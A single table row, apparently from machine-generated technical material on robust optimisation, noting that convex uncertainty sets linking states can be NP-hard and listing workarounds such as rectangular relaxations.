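| Convex set that links states | Can be NP-hard | No general proof | Penalise the adversary, or use a larger rectangular set for an upper bound |
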